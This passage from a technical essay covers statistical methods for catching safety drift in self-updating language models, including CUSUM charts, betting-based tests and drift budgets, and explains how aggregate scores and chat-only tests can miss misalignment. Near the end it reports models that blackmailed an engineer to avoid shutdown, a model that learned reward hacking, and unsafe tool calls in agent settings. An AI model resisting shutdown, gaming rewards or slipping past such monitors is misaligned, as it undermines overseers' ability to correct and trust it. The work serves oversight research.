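Choosing a control is harder for a self-updating model than for Kaplan's. The self-play data that Shao and colleagues read through already looked harmless, so training on "harmless data" isn't a clearly different alternative. One option is to have the original model, kept frozen, write all the training data. Any extra drift in the self-updating model would then come from learning from its own altered output. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar control when they froze the teacher. A control doubles the training cost, and a single run may turn out unusually well or badly, so most developers would probably use a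 control only at major versions or after an alarm.

### A budget for the total

A drift budget is a limit on the total loss in safety since the original version, however many updates produce it. The developer should check the total against this limit after each update, rather than give each update an equal share of the budget. A five-point budget spread over 50 updates would allow 0.1 points per update, which is too small for any practical test to measure.

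The budget works best if the developer accepts a new version only when tests show that it is within the limit. In the 0.3-point example, a developer with a five-point budget could require the whole 95% interval for the loss to stay below five points. With 500 prompts, a version would pass only if its measured loss was below about two points. The true loss reaches 2.1 points after seven updates, and about half of versions with that loss would fail, whereas an alarm that requires clear evidence of a loss needs 16 updates to reach 80% power. About 7% of versions with no loss would also fail by chance. Using more prompts would reduce that share.

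US regulators already apply a version of this rule to medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through a filing called a 510(k). The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, even if they have made several smaller changes since. If the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, manufacturers should file again; otherwise, they must document the change.

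A 2022 addition to Title 21 of the U.S. Code (*Food and Drugs*) lets manufacturers update a medical device without a new filing if the FDA has agreed to the changes in advance. However, only the version cleared before those changes can be used as the standard for judging later devices.

In both cases the reference can change, but only through an outside review. A model developer could likewise name a new reference after a full safety evaluation and record the checkpoint, the reason for the change and the drift from the first version. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for medical software, with a thorough expert review every couple of years and an automatic policy in between.

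When a developer adopts a new reference version, earlier drift has to keep counting toward the total allowed. Otherwise the developer could use up a five-point limit, name a new reference and start again, and doing this six times would permit a 30-point loss. If a reviewed version refuses 93% of requests instead of 95%, three points remain, unless the reviewers find and record that the model was right to stop refusing those requests. The developer can then test new versions against the original to protect the starting level, and against the current reference to protect improvements made since.

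### Drift that the comparison misses

A budget can count only the drift that someone measures. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) separates total drift from observable drift in AI agents that modify themselves. The framework divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, safety and other later training, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and changes to its weights while in use. Total drift between times t₀ and t₁ is

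D(t₀, t₁) = Σ α_ℓ d_ℓ(z_ℓ(t₀), z_ℓ(t₁)),

where z_ℓ is the state of layer ℓ, d_ℓ measures how far that layer has moved, and α_ℓ is its importance for safety. Observable drift compares only what the overseers can see at the two times, such as logs and test answers. The danger is that total drift grows much faster than observable drift.

Nobody can calculate D for a real model, because there is no agreed way to measure distance in every layer or to weight each one. The distinction still helps interpret test results, because a refusal rate close to the original's shows only that observable drift on those prompts is small.

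Tallam recommends alerts on cumulative deviation from a baseline for this reason, and gives a small example in which restoring an agent's visible self-description did not fully restore its behavior. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and its self-description called for careful answers. Tallam changed the description to call for quick, decisive ones, let the agent build up memories under the new text, and then restored the old text. A judge's score for decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0 under the new text and fell only to 5.4 after the old text was restored, so 68% of the increase remained.

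The experiment used five tasks and didn't change any weights. A larger pilot with two models also found that behavior stayed different after the text was restored, but it didn't show whether the memories caused this or whether any extra text in the prompt would have had the same effect.

If a self-updating model also has a memory, the saved reference should include the weights, the system prompt and the memory. Testing the old and new weights with the same prompt and memory isolates the effect of the weight updates. Testing each version with its own prompt and memory shows how much the whole system has changed.

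## How can evidence be added up over many checkpoints without constant false alarms?

A monitor can keep a running total of the evidence that a model has become less safe, and raise an alarm only when the total crosses a threshold chosen for the whole series of checkpoints. Testing each checkpoint separately at the usual 5% level doesn't work. If the model never changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tests is

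1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

At Composer's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a false alarm would come about every four days. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test with a fixed sample size, if repeated without end, eventually raises a false alarm even on a perfectly stable model. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a test of this kind, repeated on a rolling window of results, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

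The simplest fix is a stricter threshold. Splitting the 5% false-alarm rate across 50 tests leaves 0.1% for each, so the difference has to exceed 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable change then rises from 2.8 standard errors to 4.1. The developer also has to know in advance how many tests there will be, but a model that updates itself has no planned last version. Worse, each test still ignores earlier results, even though seven small losses in a row are much stronger evidence than one.

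### The cumulative sum chart

Factories have long used a chart that does. The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. To use it here, the tester first expresses each checkpoint's loss in standard errors,

zₜ = (s₀ − sₜ)/SE,

where s₀ is the original's refusal rate and sₜ is the rate at checkpoint t. The chart then adds up the losses:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with an alarm when Cₜ > h.

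The chart subtracts the allowance k at every test. When the model hasn't changed, zₜ averages zero, so the allowance keeps lowering the total. The max stops the total from falling below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later loss. The threshold h sets how much evidence the chart needs to raise an alarm.

In the university lectures *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting the allowance to half the loss that the chart is meant to catch. A common choice is an allowance of k = 0.5, which suits a loss of one standard error, and an alarm threshold of h = 5.

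For the model that starts at 95% and loses 0.3 points per update, testing each version on 500 prompts gives a standard error of about one point, assuming the baseline is measured precisely enough that its own error is negligible. The expected drop from the baseline is therefore about 0.3 standard errors at the first update, 0.6 at the second, and so on.

| Update | Refusal rate | Expected z | z minus allowance | Running total |
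|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 94.4% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 93.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 93.2% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 92.9% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The total crosses the threshold at update 7, when the model has lost 2.1 points. In a real run, chance would move the crossing by an update or two. The chart also gives a rough estimate of when the loss began, since the total was last at zero at update 1.

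With these settings, an unchanged model sets off a false alarm once every 931 tests on average, according to tables from the software company SAS. At Composer's pace, that is about six months. The chance of a false alarm in the first 50 tests is around 5%, compared with 92% for separate tests. A chart that watches for gains as well as losses gives false alarms twice as often, once every 465 tests.

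### How much time the chart saves

With the standard error fixed at one point, as in the table above, the CUSUM raises the alarm after about 7 updates on average. A single test against the same baseline, repeated after every update, takes 8.4 on average when its threshold is set at 3.07 standard errors to give the same spacing between false alarms. Comparing the CUSUM's average with update 10, when the single test reaches 80% power, would overstate the saving as three updates, because a repeated test has several chances to raise the alarm and often does so before its power reaches 80%. (The earlier figure of 12 for 80% power allowed for a standard error that grows as the refusal rate falls.)

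*Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a program that calculates such delays, lists published figures for a nearly identical slope of 0.316 standard errors per test. A single-test chart takes 8.0 tests on average to raise the alarm. Charts that average all the results so far, with more weight on recent ones, take 6.4 to 6.7. All of these charts give a false alarm every 465 tests on average.

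Weighted averages reduce the number of tests needed by much more when the slope is shallower. At a slope of 0.01 standard errors per test, the single-test chart needs 96 tests and the best weighted average needs 54. At one standard error per test, both need three or four.

Improving the scores can shorten detection delay more than improving how they are added up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared ways to detect when a model starts making up facts, with false alarms equally frequent for each. Adding up the scores with a CUSUM shortened the delay by 4.5 tokens, while replacing a simple scoring method with a more flexible one shortened it by 12.9 tokens.

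### What the chart requires of its baseline

If the baseline is wrong, the chart adds up the error as if it were a real loss. Suppose the original model's true refusal rate is 94.5% but the developer recorded 95%. An unchanged model then seems to have lost half a standard error at every test. According to SAS's table, the average time between false alarms falls from 931 tests to 38. It falls to 142 tests if the baseline is off by a quarter of a standard error, and to 10 if it is off by a full standard error, which is typical when the developer measured the original only once.

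Underestimating the original model's safety hides real losses. Measuring the original 16 times and averaging the results would reduce the typical random error to a quarter of a single measurement's standard error.

The baseline also has to be recorded before the decline starts. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied several detectors to long conversations in which the model's performance declined from the first turn. The streams meant to define normal behavior already contained the decline, and the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes. CUSUM rules tuned on one model also failed on two others, so the tester should set the chart's thresholds on the model under test.

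### Evidence as a bet

The CUSUM's figure of 931 depends on the scores following a bell curve with a known spread. An e-process needs weaker assumptions. It is a running measure of evidence that a tester can check at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm above a set limit. It is easiest to understand as a bettor's wealth.

The bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the new checkpoint is less safe than the original. Both versions answer the same harmful request. If both replies are safe or both are unsafe, the bettor's wealth stays the same. If only one is unsafe, the bettor wins when it came from the new checkpoint and loses when it came from the original. If the bettor stakes half of the current wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5.

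When the new checkpoint is no less safe, a win is no more likely than a loss. The average multiplier is then at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. If the wealth does become large, that is evidence that the model has changed.

The tester raises an alarm when wealth, which starts at 1, reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms. If the bets are fair, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester looks (Ville's inequality). If the chance were higher, a bettor could stop on reaching 20 and have an average wealth above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which fair bets don't allow.

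The bettor's final total depends heavily on the size of the stake. The 7B coder's loss on HarmBench could mean that 40 requests got worse and 12 got better, or that 90 got worse and 62 got better. A bettor who stakes half of the current total on each bet ends with about 2,700 units in the first case and almost nothing in the second. A bettor who stakes a fifth ends with about 100 units in the first case and 13 in the second.

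In the second case, no fixed stake would end above 20, although an ordinary paired test on the same replies gives 2.3 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. The betting test requires stronger evidence because it allows people to check the results at any time.

### The auditing test of Richter and colleagues

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use this method to compare a current model with an approved one. They need only the models' replies, so an outside auditor could run the test without access to the weights. It works as follows:

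1. Both models answer the same new prompt.
2. A scoring program gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. Call the original's score b and the current model's b′.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a bet.
4. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
5. If wealth has reached 1/α, the test stops and reports a change.
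6. Otherwise the network retrains on all the scores so far, and the next prompt follows.

The network learns which scores distinguish the two models, so nobody has to specify beforehand what the change will look like. The bet must be set before the new scores arrive, or it wouldn't be fair. The network's output stays between −½ and ½, so wealth can never fall below zero.

The tolerance ε is the largest difference between the models that the auditor will accept. Richter and colleagues measure the difference as the largest average gap φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could produce. If the true difference is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. Dividing by e^ε therefore keeps the bettor from profiting, on average, from acceptable changes.

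For example, if the gap is 0.05 on every prompt and ε is zero, the bettor's wealth grows by 5% per prompt and passes the alarm threshold of 20 after 62 prompts. With ε = 0.0038, it takes 67 prompts. With ε = 0.076, the bettor's wealth shrinks, so the alarm never sounds.

To test detection, the team fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, saved ten checkpoints of each and scored toxicity. With α at 5%, ε at zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Checkpoints further from the original took fewer prompts to detect.

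When both sets of replies came from the same unchanged model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Each rate comes from only 24 repetitions, so "below 5%" means at most one false alarm. The mathematical guarantee is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment.

Choosing the tolerance ε takes some judgment. One option in the paper is 0.0038, the difference measured when the same Llama model uses other sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five versions of Llama trained on ordinary tasks, every time. The most toxic of the five, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and handle altered sentences, was further from the original than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

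The test responds to any change, including an improvement, so someone has to check the scores after an alarm to see which way they moved. In a second experiment, it compared Llama's translations with those of a better translator and nearly always detected a difference after only 100 samples. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor triggered only by a rare phrase. Even with betting, confirming a loss of 0.3 points would take tens of thousands of prompts.

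### From one comparison to a series of versions

The 5% limit in that test covers one comparison between two models. A developer who starts a new test for each of 50 unchanged versions could again expect two or three false alarms.

One solution is to give each new version a smaller share of a single error budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives the kth proposed change a share proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)). These shares have a finite sum, so the chance of ever making a mistake stays bounded even if the changes never end.

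The 50th change gets about 1/1,600 of the first one's share, so the bettor's wealth must grow about 1,600 times as much before the alarm sounds. Because wealth multiplies with each win, that takes only 18 more straight wins at a stake of one half. But a slow regression rarely produces straight wins, so the test is noticeably weaker for later versions.

Another solution is to let one bettor play on across all the versions. The difficulty is that a bettor who loses money through a long stable period has little left when the model finally changes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by sending in a new bettor, with one new unit, at every step. If Sₜ is the multiplier at step t, the total wealth of all the bettors is

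Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Sₜ.

After t steps the bettors have brought in t units, so if nothing has changed, their total wealth averages at most t. A false alarm sounds only when the total is at least 1/α, so the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/α steps.

This guarantee is weaker than a single e-process's, because false alarms will eventually occur, and α must be much smaller. Shin and colleagues used 0.001 to follow a basketball team's results game by game, which allows a false alarm at most every 1,000 games on average, and the detector flagged the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season. In a safety test, the choice of α depends on what counts as a step. If each prompt is a step and each checkpoint is tested on 500 prompts, an α of 0.001 allows a false alarm as often as every two checkpoints on average.

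Shin and colleagues also describe a version that tracks the richest bettor's wealth instead of the total, and the CUSUM chart is a special case of it. When the scores follow a bell curve and the bet is tuned to a loss of one standard error, the logarithm of that bettor's wealth is exactly the CUSUM with k = 0.5. A threshold of 5 corresponds to a wealth of e⁵, or about 148, so the general theory guarantees false alarms no more often than once every 148 tests. SAS's figure of 931 is higher because it is calculated from the exact shape of the bell curve.

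### Monitoring by betting

These methods need to know how an unchanged model behaves. A developer can rerun the original model, but a hospital that buys an AI product usually can't. In October 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues adapted the approach to a single stream of text or images in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. Their method uses a calibration set, a small sample from before any change, instead of a second model.

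At each step, the bettor looks at the past data, guesses what has changed and when, and chooses a function that should be high after the change and low before it. The return on the bet is the function's value for the next item minus its average over the calibration set. The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, but in the team's experiments 30 items were enough.

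In one version, a language model makes the guesses by proposing yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. When the share of reviews mentioning the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, this version found the right question and detected the change fastest. A fixed monitor that the team had set to track the right topic from the start was slower because its description of the topic matched the actual change poorly.

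The third experiment is the closest to watching a model's updates. It used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and compared the drafts and the doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors were substantially faster than the fixed ones. The questions they produced also showed that the new drafts were more concise, so doctors less often had to restructure them or cut irrelevant content.

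A similar monitor could identify a change in a self-updating model's replies that no one had thought to probe. But the changes in these experiments were abrupt, and the two artificial ones were large. The method assumes a single switch from one stable state to another, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test it on a slow decline.

### Slow slopes and sudden steps

The table shows approximately how many tests each of four methods needs to raise an alarm after a loss begins, for the 0.3-point slope and for a sudden three-point drop. It assumes a standard error of one point and an exactly known baseline. The figures for the single test and the CUSUM are averages, at a rate of one false alarm per 931 tests. Those for the e-process and the trend line are calculated along the expected path. The e-process uses one bettor, who starts at the first update, bets on a loss of one standard error and stops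 at a wealth of 20. The tester refits the trend line, which starts at the baseline, after each update and applies the single test's threshold of 3.07 standard errors.

| Method | 0.3 points per update from the start | The same slope after 50 stable updates | A three-point drop after 50 stable updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated single test | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| CUSUM | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| One e-process | 6 | 15 | 12 |
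| Fitted trend line | 7 | 10 | 5 |

The e-process has the strongest guarantee, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, and it is the fastest method if the safety loss begins at once. After 50 stable updates, however, the bettor has typically lost nearly everything and has to win it back. Adding new bettors removes this weakness and produces a method much like the CUSUM.

The trend line works well when the slope is steady. A developer who fits it once, at a time chosen in advance, could use the ordinary threshold and would have 80% power after six updates. Without a well-measured baseline, reaching that power would take about 11 tests, because the line's starting point would also be uncertain. The line is also slow to reflect a sudden drop, because the flat stretch before the drop pulls the slope toward zero.

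The CUSUM catches small sudden drops much sooner than a single-test chart does, but the single-test chart is slightly faster for large ones. In a comparison by the software company JMP, the CUSUM takes 10 tests to catch a drop of one standard error, and the single-test chart takes 44. For a drop of three standard errors, the CUSUM takes 2.6 tests and the single-test chart takes 2.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with medical images. They recommend the single-test chart for individual outliers and the CUSUM for small, persistent drift. A developer can run both, as long as the two share the false-alarm allowance.

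Small, sudden drops are slow to detect with any method. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM on right-or-wrong answers to check whether accuracy has dropped at companies that host AI models. The expected delay grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the drop, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to catch. The delay rises less sharply for a steady decline because the loss keeps growing. With a CUSUM, a decline one quarter as steep takes only about twice as long to catch.

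### When every checkpoint gets the same prompts

All these figures assume that chance errors in one test are unrelated to those in the next. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for refusals, but warns that a deployed model's outputs depend on one another. Reusing the same prompts creates a particular form of dependence.

Reusing the same prompts is partly helpful because luck in choosing them mostly cancels, as in any paired comparison. The remaining randomness comes from the replies and is new at each test. The tester can measure it by running the original model repeatedly, and should use that figure as the standard error.

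Changes that persist can cause false alarms. Suppose an update makes the model comply with four of the 500 test prompts it used to refuse, while its changes on other prompts cancel out. Its general refusal rate stays the same, but later versions inherit the four changed answers, so every score is 0.8 points too low. After the allowance is subtracted, the CUSUM rises by 0.3 per test and raises a false alarm about 17 tests later.

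The alarm is correct for those four prompts but not for harmful requests in general. A trend line gives the same kind of false alarm when several such changes happen to be in the same direction, because the usual formula for its standard error assumes that each checkpoint's deviation is independent of the earlier ones.

Betting doesn't avoid the problem. The methods of Shin and colleagues don't require independent observations, but each bet must still be fair given everything that came before. Someone who has already seen those four prompts change knows how they will probably come out next time, so the bets are no longer fair as a test of requests in general. Zhou and colleagues assume independent observations and don't study repeated use of one test set. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires new paired tests for each proposed update,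 but doesn't claim that its guarantee holds under every kind of dependence.

Reusing the same test questions does more damage when the test decides which version to keep. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) let small Qwen2.5 models revise their own system prompts and tested each revision on the same 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, a rule that kept any higher-scoring revision accepted 13 to 21 useless or harmful ones per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. A betting test that compared old and new answers question by question accepted almost none.

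Its 5% limit applies to each decision, though, so it could still accept two or three of 50 useless revisions. It also accepts only revisions shown to be better. An update meant to improve coding would rarely improve refusals, so a safety version would have to test whether any loss is smaller than a set margin.

Drawing new prompts for every checkpoint would make the choice of questions independent again, but it would use up a test set quickly. SALAD-Bench has about 21,300 requests, enough for 42 separate batches of 500, which would last less than nine days at Composer's pace. Running the chart on a fixed set and saving the rest to check alarms uses fewer prompts. If the loss also appears on requests that weren't used on any earlier checkpoint, it isn't just a quirk of the fixed set.

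## Why can the overall safety score stay flat while dispositions change?

An overall safety score can stay flat while one disposition worsens because averaging dilutes the loss, gains elsewhere offset it, or the test leaves out the conditions in which the model has changed. Tracking the score with running totals or betting tests doesn't solve this problem, since a loss that doesn't affect the score adds no evidence.

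### How averaging dilutes a loss

In a preliminary run, Kaplan gave 282 probes on seven dimensions to Qwen3.5-9B and to a version fine-tuned only on harmful medical advice. The overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the run detected no overall change. But the rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight. The oversight result was borderline.

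If the seven dimensions counted equally and the other five had not changed, those two losses would have lowered the average by (18 + 16)/7 = 4.9 points. The measured fall was about half that, so the other five must have risen by about three points on average. About 25 probes per dimension are too few to tell whether those gains were real or due to chance.

When d dimensions have equal weight, a loss of Δ points in m of them lowers the average by mΔ/d. If the errors are independent, averaging also divides the standard error by √d. Measured in standard errors, the loss in the average is therefore m/√d times the loss in one affected dimension. With seven dimensions, that factor is 0.38 when one dimension drops, so the loss is harder to detect in the average than in that dimension's own score. When three drop, the factor is 1.13, and the loss is slightly easier to detect in the average.

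Even training on good examples can make a model less aligned in a narrow domain. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that four models fine-tuned on well-behaved answers from one domain at a time, such as privacy, became more misaligned mainly in that domain. After privacy training, Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy questions. Broad alignment tests showed no considerable increase in misalignment.

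### Gains that offset losses

A score can also stay level because the model improves on some questions as it gets worse on others. With reasoning off, the Qwen model that Kaplan trained on correct medical advice gave the aligned answer to self-interest probes 5 points more often than the original, but it refused 31 points fewer harmful requests. Pooling the answers to the 180 self-interest probes and 35 harmful requests would give a change of

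(180 × 5 − 35 × 31)/215 = −0.9 points.

Giving the two tests equal weight would give −13 points instead. (The five-point gain was marginal, and it disappeared as a clear result when Kaplan set aside replies that had misread the question.)

Two public safety tests can disagree in the same way. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes results for an 8B Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The final model gave far fewer harmful replies than the original on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer that averaged the two scores could find little change, and one that ran only SORRY-Bench would conclude that math training had made the model safer.

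Scoring harmless and harmful questions together can hide a change in how often a model answers both. XSTest has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. If an update makes a model 10 percentage points more likely to answer each kind, it handles 25 more safe questions correctly and 20 more unsafe ones wrongly, so its combined score rises by only about one point.

A tester who has stored every outcome can easily find offsetting changes within a single set of requests. Suppose that, of 500 harmful requests, a new version answers 20 that the original refused and refuses 20 that the original answered. The refusal rate is the same, but 40 outcomes have switched. If two runs of the original differ on only 10 requests, the model has almost certainly changed, and the 20 new failures are worth reading.

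### Little room at the top of the scale

When a model already gives the safe answer nearly every time, a large change in its tendencies may move the score very little. Suppose an update cuts the ratio of safe to unsafe answers by two-thirds. On questions where the ratio was 1 to 1, the safe rate drops from 50% to 25%. On questions where it was 99 to 1, the ratio becomes 33 to 1, and the safe rate drops from 99% to 97.1%. With 400 questions of each kind, the first drop is more than seven standard errors and the second is about two.

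Kaplan's probes could detect the smallest differences in Qwen with reasoning on. But a model near the top of the scale loses fewer points for the same underlying change, so the test may still be less sensitive there.

A finer scale doesn't help if the scores bunch at the top. With reasoning on, 97% of the replies from the Qwen model trained on correct advice got the top score on Kaplan's seven-point scale. Kaplan recommends writing questions on which the starting model doesn't score at either end of the scale.

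### Labels with a threshold

A label such as "safe" or "unsafe" registers nothing until a reply crosses the line between them. Imagine a judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 100 and labels replies above 50 as unsafe. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, a steady rise in their average produces these rates:

| Average harmfulness score | Replies labeled unsafe |
|---|---|
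| 20 | about 0% |
| 30 | 0.6% |
| 40 | 10.6% |
| 50 | 50% |

The average rises by ten points each time. Someone who saw only the labels would report a long stable period and then a collapse.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives a real example of a label that was too coarse. The researchers compared gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with models they had trained to follow a written set of rules. A judge found no egregious misalignment in any of the models, so a monitor that counted only egregious answers would have shown no difference between them. But subtle misalignment appeared in 1.0% of gpt-oss-20b's answers and in 15.0% to 40.5% of the trained models' answers, depending on how the researchers had presented the rules. Some of the subtly misaligned answers were flagged as politically sensitive, which is not necessarily dangerous, so the figures may overstate the loss of safety.

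Grading replies on a scale can help, but it isn't always better than using a label. After Llama was trained on correct advice, Kaplan's graded judge detected a small shift that the label had missed. But the judge missed a fall in Qwen's refusals that the label had detected.

### A change that appears only with reasoning off

The largest hidden change in Kaplan's study depended on whether the model could reason before answering, and had little to do with how the scores were combined.

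Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The rest of the answers were correct. The copy trained only on correct answers served as the reference. Each copy then answered the probes with reasoning on and off, along with 240 medical questions not seen in training.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
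|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged, and a second copy trained with a different random seed gave a similar result. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points less aligned on self-interest. Measurements of the model's internal activity had also shifted. Llama 3.1 8B, which can't reason before answering, drifted by 19 points when trained on 75% harmful advice and by 31 points at 100%, much closer to Qwen's behavior with reasoning off.

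The exact size of the hidden drift is less certain than it appears in the table. Kaplan remeasured the 75% model without reasoning in two later experiments and found drifts of 21 and 23 points, compared with 30 in the table. All three figures are far above 1.2.

Kaplan capped the model's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and then made it answer. A little reasoning hid most of the change.

| Reasoning allowed | Drift at 75% harmful | Drift at 100% harmful |
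|---|---|---|
| none | −20.9 points | −39.8 points |
| 256 tokens | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 tokens | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 tokens | −4.4 | −16.9 |

At 75% harmful, allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift, even though the model hit that limit before it finished reasoning in 87% of the runs. Allowing more reasoning reduced the drift only slightly further. The four-point drift at 4,096 tokens was detectable, unlike the 1.2-point drift in the main experiment. This may be because the main experiment discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and the longest deliberations may account for more of the drift.

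### Why reasoning might hide the drift

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right.

The first possible explanation is a mismatch between training and testing. The medical examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. To test this, Kaplan replaced the model's reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence. The drift at 75% harmful was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with filler, and 5 with the model's own reasoning. This suggests that having a reasoning phase helps even if it contains only filler, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear.

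Another possibility is that deliberation allows the original safety training to influence the answer again. This would explain why real reasoning works better than dots. It also fits the finding that the model's written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% model combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model does not appear to have been hiding harmful plans behind aligned answers.

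The last explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning raised even the reference model's aligned rate on self-interest, from 84% to 97%, which left less room for differences. Kaplan argues that this can't account for everything, and a rough calculation supports this. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful advice cut the ratio of aligned to other answers to about a fifth of the reference model's. With reasoning on, the same cut in the ratio would lower the aligned rate from the reference model's 96.6% to 84%, or about 12 points, but the measured fall was 1.2 points.

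Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help separate the first two explanations. The answer matters for self-updating models because a self-play loop often trains on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Such a loop might produce drift that shows up with reasoning on if the mismatch is the main cause, but the drift could still be hidden with reasoning on if deliberation restores the safety training.

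These results come from two models with 8 to 9 billion weights, only one of which reasons, and from drift that Kaplan induced on purpose with harmful data. Most of the harmful shares rest on a single training run. Kaplan also cites Chua and colleagues, who found misaligned answers with reasoning on in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but trained it only on all-harmful or all-correct data. Nobody has shown how much harmful data a model of that size can be trained on before reasoning stops masking the effect.

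Even so, testing with reasoning off is an easy precaution. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a safety result obtained with long reasoning may not apply to the product people use.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

A test can also miss a change if it only covers conversation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), that had learned to cheat on its rewards in training and had become misaligned. Further safety training on chat-style prompts reduced its misalignment on chat-like tests to zero, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

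Anthropic has since traced a similar gap to the limited coverage of its safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all of the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. In fictional dilemmas, those models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Adding descriptions of tools to the training prompts substantially reduced such behavior, even though the requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help with them.

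Chat training can carry over to agent behavior, so the gap isn't inevitable. In the same work, training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the misaligned actions. Training on scenarios like those in the test also lowered the rate of misaligned actions on that test, but it didn't reduce misalignment on separate measures. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

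Two experiments from 2026 measured the gap with matched requests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests, both in plain chat and with tools for tasks such as sending money or retrieving patient records. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B looked about equally safe in chat, refusing 75% and 76% of the requests. With tools, Qwen made an unsafe call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Llama did so on 23%.

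The lowest figure was 10%, for a small Command R model, partly because the model rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tools to use, so the difference in wording may explain part of the gap between the two settings. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the requests and the model fixed and changed only the surrounding instructions. The refusal rate fell from 58% with an ordinary chat prompt to 3% with an agent's role description, tool instructions and tool specifications.

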